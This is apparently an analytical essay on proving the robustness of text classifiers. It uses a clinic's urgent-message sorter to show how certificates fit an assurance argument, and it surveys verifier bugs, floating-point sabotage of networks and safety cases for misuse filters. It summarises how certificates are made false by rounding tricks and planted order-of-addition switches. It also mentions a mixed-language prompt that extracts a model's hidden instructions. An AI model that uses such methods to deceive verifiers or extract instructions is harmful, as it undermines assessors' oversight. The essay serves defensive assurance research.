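Khlaaf and Ryan give a more cautious account for autonomous vehicles in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*. Formal methods traditionally assume that engineers can determine what a system does through its design. This assumption fails for machine learning as a whole, because the design determines how the system learns but not what it will learn. Analysing the weights after training solves part of this problem, but a verifier still needs a specification, and nobody has written one for most of what a text classifier should do.

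### The record of regulatory use

None of these documents records a regulator accepting a robustness certificate for a text classifier as evidence. The nearest published precedent is the ForMuLA project, which did not involve text or product approval.

A certificate could still have formed part of an approval without any public record, because providers normally give their technical documentation to authorities or assessors without publishing it. The documents above also don't include the detailed guidance that regulators issue for medical devices, lending or online safety. A clinic that wants to rely on a certificate would have to ask its assessor beforehand how much the proof would count.

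## What a certificate can support in an assurance argument

How much a certificate supports an assurance argument depends on the argument it is used in. For example, a clinic might use a classifier to sort patients' messages into "urgent" and "routine". Patients write in another company's app, whose writing assistant replaces some of their words with simpler or more formal ones. The company updates the assistant without notice, and the clinic receives only the altered text. The clinic therefore needs to know that the classifier will recognise urgent messages whatever replacements the assistant makes.

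The clinic could test the classifier on the assistant's current output, but the result might no longer apply after the next update. A certificate covers every version of the assistant that uses only substitutes from a permitted list.

### An argument for the sorter

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, offer templates for arguments about systems with machine-learning components. For a short argument like the clinic's, five kinds of step are enough, all of which Stroud lists:

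- Concretion makes a vague claim precise.
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object.
- Calculation or proof derives a claim mathematically.
- Evidence incorporation ties a claim to something measured.

The clinic starts by making its claim specific, a step called concretion. It replaces "the sorter is safe" with "the sorter labels no more than 8% of urgent messages routine". This target is demanding, given that the usable first-stage screen in the Medicaid study missed about 15% of the hazards.

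Decomposition then gives five sub-claims, and a certificate supports only one of them.

| Sub-claim | Does a certificate support it? | Other evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The specification matches real rewording | No | Messages from before and after the assistant changed them |
| The decision is stable within the specification | Yes | None, if the proof applies to the running software |
| The decisions are correct | No | Clinicians' labels for a random sample of messages |
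| The proof applies to the running software | No | A checked verifier, and matching arithmetic and text preparation |
| Inputs stay like those tested | No | Newly labelled samples after launch |

If an urgent message has a certified "urgent" label as the patient typed it, the assistant uses only listed substitutes, and the software behaves as proved, then a nurse sees the message at once. A miss requires at least one of these conditions to fail, so

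$$\text{miss rate} \le q_{\text{label}} + q_{\text{spec}} + q_{\text{soft}} + q_{\text{drift}}$$

- $q_{\text{label}}$ is the share of urgent messages, as patients typed them at the time of the test, that lack a certified "urgent" label. It covers both correctness and stability.
- $q_{\text{spec}}$ is the share that the assistant changes in ways the list doesn't cover.
- $q_{\text{soft}}$ is the share for which the running software gives a label that the proof rules out.
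- $q_{\text{drift}}$ measures how much the messages that patients type have changed since the test. It is the smallest share of the new messages that one would have to replace to get the old mix back.

The sum is still an upper limit if several failures affect the same message, because it counts that message more than once. *Assuring Transformative Technologies* (Bloomfield, 2024) likewise recommends a conservative sum of the doubts that remain in an argument.

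### Filling in the numbers

Suppose clinicians label messages until they have found 1,000 urgent ones. If 8.2% of messages are urgent, as in the Medicaid study, they have to read about 12,000. The classifier labels 980 of the 1,000 correctly, and the verifier certifies 960 of those. The observed $q_{\text{label}}$ is 4%, and its upper limit at 95% confidence is 5.2%.

The app company supplies 1,000 urgent messages in both versions, and five contain a change that is not on the list. This puts the upper limit on $q_{\text{spec}}$ at 1.1%, but only for the current version of the assistant. To rely on this figure after an update, the clinic needs either a new sample or a contract that binds the company to the list.

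For $q_{\text{soft}}$, engineers run 30,000 messages through both the verified copy of the classifier and the live system, and the labels never differ. This result gives an upper limit of 0.01% on the disagreement rate for ordinary messages. It is weaker evidence about the rare rewrites on which the two programs might disagree.

The clinic has no data on $q_{\text{drift}}$ before launch, so it assumes a limit of 1% and records this as an assumption. The total is 7.3%, below the 8% target. Confidence in the total is lower than in each part, because three limits that each hold with 95% confidence are guaranteed to hold together with only 85% confidence. To guarantee 95% overall, each limit would need to hold with about 98.3% confidence.

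The clinic needs the certificate because the assistant may change patients' words unpredictably. Without it, the clinic would have no proved limit on misses after the next update. If patients' words always arrived unchanged, the clinic could use the ordinary miss rate of 2%, with an upper limit of 2.9%, and wouldn't need a certificate.

### Errors in the verifier

A certificate describes a mathematical function, but the clinic uses a program to process patients' messages. The clinic's argument assumes that what the certificate says about the function is also true of the program. This assumption can fail because of errors in the verifier's mathematics or code, in the arithmetic of the verifier or the classifier, or in how the text is prepared.

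Researchers usually prove by hand that a verifier's bounding rules are sound. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, automate this with a tool called ProveSound. Take the rule for ReLU. If the input $x$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, a common upper bound is the line

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}$$

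ProveSound passes such a rule to a solver, which searches for values of $l$, $u$ and $x$ that satisfy the conditions but break the bound. If no such values exist, the rule is sound. To cover networks of any shape, ProveSound uses symbols instead of particular weights to represent the part of the network that a rule applies to.

*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses ProveSound to check rules written by a language model. When a rule fails, the model receives a counterexample and tries again. The model produced a sound rule for HardSigmoid, an activation function that had no such rule in the literature for a widely used linear relaxation method. Only rules that pass the check are kept, so the model's mistakes do not make the final rules unsound.

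ProveSound checks rules written in a small, purpose-built language. It doesn't check the large libraries that people run, so a sound rule can still have a faulty implementation. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to find such faults. They trained 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples, which lay so close to the decision boundary that attacks with 1,000 restarts didn't find them. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must contain a bug.

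The well-known verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou have all reported proofs of false properties. Marabou did so for 19 of 20 false properties on two small image transformers. The other two did so on networks with pooling layers, which average neighbouring values. Both relied on auto_LiRPA, the library from Xu and colleagues, which wrongly assumed that a pooling window always moves by its own width. The developers have since fixed the bug, which probably didn't affect the published results for text transformers because they don't use this kind of pooling.

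The shared bug also shows that two verifiers can agree without providing independent evidence. Stroud describes a nuclear industry rule that a justification must cover the manufacturer's own work and independent checks in separate parts, and that nobody may count the same technique in both. A clinic's second verifier should therefore not share a library with the first. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included the planted counterexamples as a benchmark, so a clinic can also ask how its verifier performed on them.

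Developers can also prove that the verifier's own program is correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) does this for a certifier based on Lipschitz constants, using Dafny, a programming language that checks such proofs. The work uncovered soundness errors in the design and code of earlier certifiers.

A small trusted program can check each result a verifier produces. In TorchLean (George et al.), an ordinary verifier can produce the bounds, and the proof checker Lean then checks them against the network's definition, so a bug in the verifier can't cause a false proof to be accepted. The proof doesn't cover the code that runs the network on a graphics processor.

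### Rounding and the order of additions

Most verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, but deployed networks round after every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to systematically attack image classifiers. They dimmed an image until an exact verifier barely certified it, then used the verifier to find an allowed change that brought the margin very close to zero. Random changes of up to one five-millionth of the brightness range could then change the deployed network's prediction.

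This attack relies on an exact verifier, which certifies inputs up to the true boundary. A looser method leaves a margin that might absorb the rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on the certifier verified in Dafny, using three image networks. The certifier issued false certificates, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, a search found no false certificates for any test image.

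Murray then altered the weights of a digit classifier, adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect at the output. Mathematically, the two changes almost exactly cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause rounding errors that obscure small differences between scores. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

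A verifier can subtract an allowance for rounding error from the margin. With Murray's method, the certified share fell only from 95.7% to 95.5% for digits, but from 46.1% to 18.9% for the colour photographs. Measuring the actual rounding errors before deployment raised the share for photographs to 33.0%. For a verifier that propagates linear bounds, the share of the same photographs both certified and classified correctly fell from 41.3% to 3.0%, even though Murray's allowance for it covered only part of the rounding error. Verifiers for text also propagate bounds through the layers, so they may face similar losses.

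Precision matters even more when a deployer saves money by running the network in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray could certify nothing at that precision. The worst-case error of a sum grows with the number of products $n$ multiplied by the largest relative rounding error, which is $2^{-11}$ for the standard 16-bit format. Murray's certifier refuses a network when this figure reaches 1. For the photographs it is

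$$3072 \times 2^{-11} = 1.5$$

The feed-forward layers of the small GPT-2 contain sums of 3,072 products. Chips that keep running totals in 32 bits have smaller errors, but the proof has to model this. Murray's theory excludes smooth activation functions and the softmax, so it doesn't yet cover transformers.

Even if the verifier rounds carefully, its certificate may not hold for a live system that performs the additions in a different order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0, because $2^{24} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$, while $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid such sums in a digit classifier to switch its behaviour. One version classified 98.11% of digits correctly when a graphics processor handled them in batches of ten, and 0.11% when it handled them one at a time.

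Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations. All of them missed the switch that detected a change of precision and the hardest of the three that detected a change in the order of additions. They also proved that interval bounds hold for the running network if the verifier copies its precision and order of additions. This requires a system that always uses the same order, but *TAO* (2025) notes that real systems often don't, because scheduling and merged operations change it. The usual files for exchanging networks also leave out such details, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

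The large failures in these studies came from sabotaged networks. Murray's searches suggest that rounding is a small risk for a network that the clinic trained itself and runs in 32-bit arithmetic. If the weights come from a supplier who gains by passing an assessment, the clinic needs a proof that accounts for rounding.

### From the patient's text to the network's input

Ordinary software mistakes can also make the live system differ from the one the proof covers. George and colleagues list wrong padding, attention masks and preprocessing among the errors that produce a valid certificate for the wrong computation. Padding extends short messages to a common length, and a mask makes the attention layers ignore it. If the live system omits the mask, the padding affects the label. TorchLean includes the mask in its formal definition of attention, so the mask is an explicit assumption in any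 proof.

The tokeniser is a particular risk for text. If the live version splits "breathlessness" into three tokens and the verifier's version splits it into two, every later token sits at a different position. Length limits must also match. A clinic that certified only the first 32 tokens of each message but ran the live classifier on the first 128 would have proofs about different inputs from the ones it classifies. The decision rule must match too. If staff lower the threshold for "urgent" after launch, the old certificates describe a classifier that the clinic no longer uses.

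Engineers can catch many of these errors by logging the token IDs that reach the live network and comparing them with the verifier's input. The comparison should include rewritten messages as well as originals, because a mismatch may affect only some of the substitutes.

The clinic must also link each certificate to the version of the classifier it covers. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao (2026) proposes a machine-readable record containing a claim, the way it was measured, the result, the context and a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the model file). Retraining or compressing the model changes the hash, so an automatic check can block a release that relies on a certificate for an earlier version.

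Zhao's rules for combining such records need more care. For two models that vote together, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests 0.6 as a conservative score for the pair. But if each score is the share of inputs on which that model is robust, both models may be robust on only 40% of inputs. On the rest, an attacker can change at least one model's prediction, and perhaps the result of the vote.

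### When certified training pays

Whether certified training is worth the loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs depends on how often attackers alter them. On sentences from film reviews, the ordinary transformer of Xu and colleagues was 82.0% accurate, and at least 38.7% accurate if an attacker could swap up to six words. The certifiably trained one was 78.5% accurate on unaltered sentences and at least 77.4% accurate under the same attack.

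Suppose an attacker alters a share $a$ of the inputs and always finds the worst allowed rewrite. If both models perform under attack at their guaranteed minimum, their average accuracies in percent are

$$\text{ordinary: } 82.0 - 43.3a, \qquad \text{certified: } 78.5 - 1.1a$$

The two models are equally accurate on average when $a = 3.5/42.2$, or about 8.3%. So if all errors are equally serious, the ordinary model is more accurate on average whenever the attacker alters fewer than about 8% of inputs.

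This conclusion holds even though both accuracy figures under attack are lower limits. If the certified model kept its full 78.5% under attack and the ordinary one really fell to 38.7%, the ordinary model would still be more accurate overall with up to 8.1% of inputs attacked. Above that share, which model is more accurate depends on the ordinary model's true accuracy under attack. If that were 60%, the break-even share would be 17%, and at 70% it would be 32%.

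The break-even share is also sensitive to the ordinary model's accuracy on unaltered text, which Xu and colleagues report from a single training run. The share would fall to about 6% if that accuracy were one percentage point lower, and rise to about 10% if it were one point higher.

Huang and colleagues checked every allowed rewrite in their 2019 experiments, so their results allow an exact calculation. The table gives the share of attacked inputs above which the certified network is more accurate on average.

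| Texts and changes | Compared with ordinary training | Compared with training on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Film, synonyms | 32% | 63% |
| Film, typos | 8% | 9% |
| News, typos | 8% | 35% |

For synonyms, the break-even share is much higher than 8%. Those networks weren't transformers, and the attacker could swap at most three words, but the result still suggests that a low certified figure can make an ordinary model look more fragile than it is.

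Errors rarely cost the same in practice. If an error on an attacked input costs $k$ times as much as one on an unaltered input, the break-even share for the two transformers becomes

$$a = \frac{3.5}{3.5 + 38.7k}$$

This is 0.9% for $k = 10$ and 0.09% for $k = 100$, so a deployer who expects few but very harmful attacks could still prefer the certified model.

The clinic's writing assistant picks words without regard to the classifier, so unlike an attacker, it will seldom hit on the worst combination. If the film-review figures carried over, certified training would add about 35 errors per 1,000 unaltered messages while protecting against combinations that may almost never occur. The clinic would have a stronger proof, but its classifier would probably make more mistakes. The clinic would also have to count missed urgent messages separately from false alarms, because the published accuracies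 combine the two.

### How much weight a proof deserves

People who favour proof as evidence can point out that testing greatly overstated the robustness of the attack-trained network in the typo experiment and of most of the defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke. Test results become weaker evidence as attackers improve, while a valid certificate stays true. An assessor can also check a proof without trusting the developer, who must state exactly what the system should withstand when writing the specification.

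Supporters can also read the audits of verifiers as good news. A single counterexample is enough to refute a claimed proof, so researchers can find errors and developers can fix them. As more of a verifier's rules and results are checked, an assessor has to trust less of its software. Murray's search also found no false certificates at the usual radii in networks that nobody had tampered with.

Critics answer that a proof may strengthen the part of the argument that needed it least. In the clinic's calculation, a perfectly stable classifier and a perfect verifier would lower the limit on misses only from 7.3% to about 5%. The remaining doubt comes from wrong labels, unlisted changes and drift. Stroud quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that safety is a property of a system, not of a component. On this view, an assessor who reads "provably robust" may think the proof covers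 the whole service when it covers only one step.

Pursuing certificates can also make a system worse. A developer may choose a smaller or less accurate model because a verifier can handle it. A dishonest supplier can alter a network to mislead a verifier, as the examples by Murray and by Szász and colleagues show. Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier that does not account for rounding provides no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or networks.

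Much of this dispute comes from weighing the same certificate against different claims. Bloomfield recommends asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. One measure he lists, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

$$\frac{P(E \mid C) - P(E \mid \text{not } C)}{P(E \mid C) + P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

where $E$ is the evidence and $C$ the claim. It is close to 1 for strong support and 0 for none.

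Let $C$ be the claim that one message's label is stable. If the verifier certifies 80% of stable messages and, because of undiscovered bugs, 0.1% of unstable ones, the measure is 0.998. Supporters are therefore right that a certificate is strong evidence for this claim. Now let $C$ be the claim that the sorter misses no more than 8% of urgent messages. Suppose an assessor believes that 60% of acceptable sorters would have good certificates, as would 50% of unacceptable ones. The measure is then only 0.09, which supports the critics' view that certificates are weak evidence for a claim like this.

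They disagree about whether anyone can establish the other sub-claims. If the clinic has good evidence for those, the certificate becomes decisive, because nothing else limits the effect of future word choices. If the specification matches real rewording poorly, the same certificate adds almost nothing. The answer varies between deployments because a contract can hold a writing assistant to a list of substitutes but can't bind an attacker who is free to write the whole message.

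The risk of false confidence also depends on how assessors behave. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of assessors the same safety case, one with a certificate and one without, and counting how many in each group ask about the specification. None of the works discussed here reports such an experiment. Bloomfield's method offers some protection by separating deductive steps from inductive ones and recording "defeaters", specific reasons for doubting a claim. In the clinic's case, the certificate and the sum are deductive, while every step from a sample to future messages is inductive. One defeater would be that the next version of the assistant may shorten sentences as well as replace words.

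### Safety cases for misuse filters

Developers rely mainly on adversarial testing to argue that their filters stop people from misusing language models. *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) sketches an assurance case of this kind. Its claims concern particular defences, such as a filter that rejects prompts with improbable wording, and known attacks appear as counterclaims. A linked database records each attack's measured success rate. In one example, a prompt that mixes Chinese and English characters makes a model reveal its hidden instructions half the time.

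An assurance case based on adversarial testing can address a much broader claim than a certificate can, because testers may try paraphrases, translations, role play or anything else. When someone finds a new attack, engineers add its success rate to the case, and the claim it contradicts needs a new defence. By contrast, a certificate remains true when someone gets past the certified classifier with a text outside the perturbation set, so the assessor has to notice that the certificate no longer addresses the threat.

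Even 1,000 failed attacks in testing don't give a firm limit on how often future attacks will succeed, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random. Developers can more easily defend a claim about effort, such as that skilled people need hundreds of hours to find a way through the filter. Such a claim needs evidence about who the attackers are, and new tools can quickly make it false.

A certificate can't replace this argument, because nobody can write down a perturbation set that contains every harmful prompt. It could support a narrower claim after testers find a prompt that gets past the filter and engineers retrain the filter to catch it. A certificate for the retrained filter would prove that no combination of listed word swaps gets that prompt through again. For a large pre-trained filter, randomized smoothing is the most practical way to get this certificate, provided the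 service runs the full vote on every prompt.
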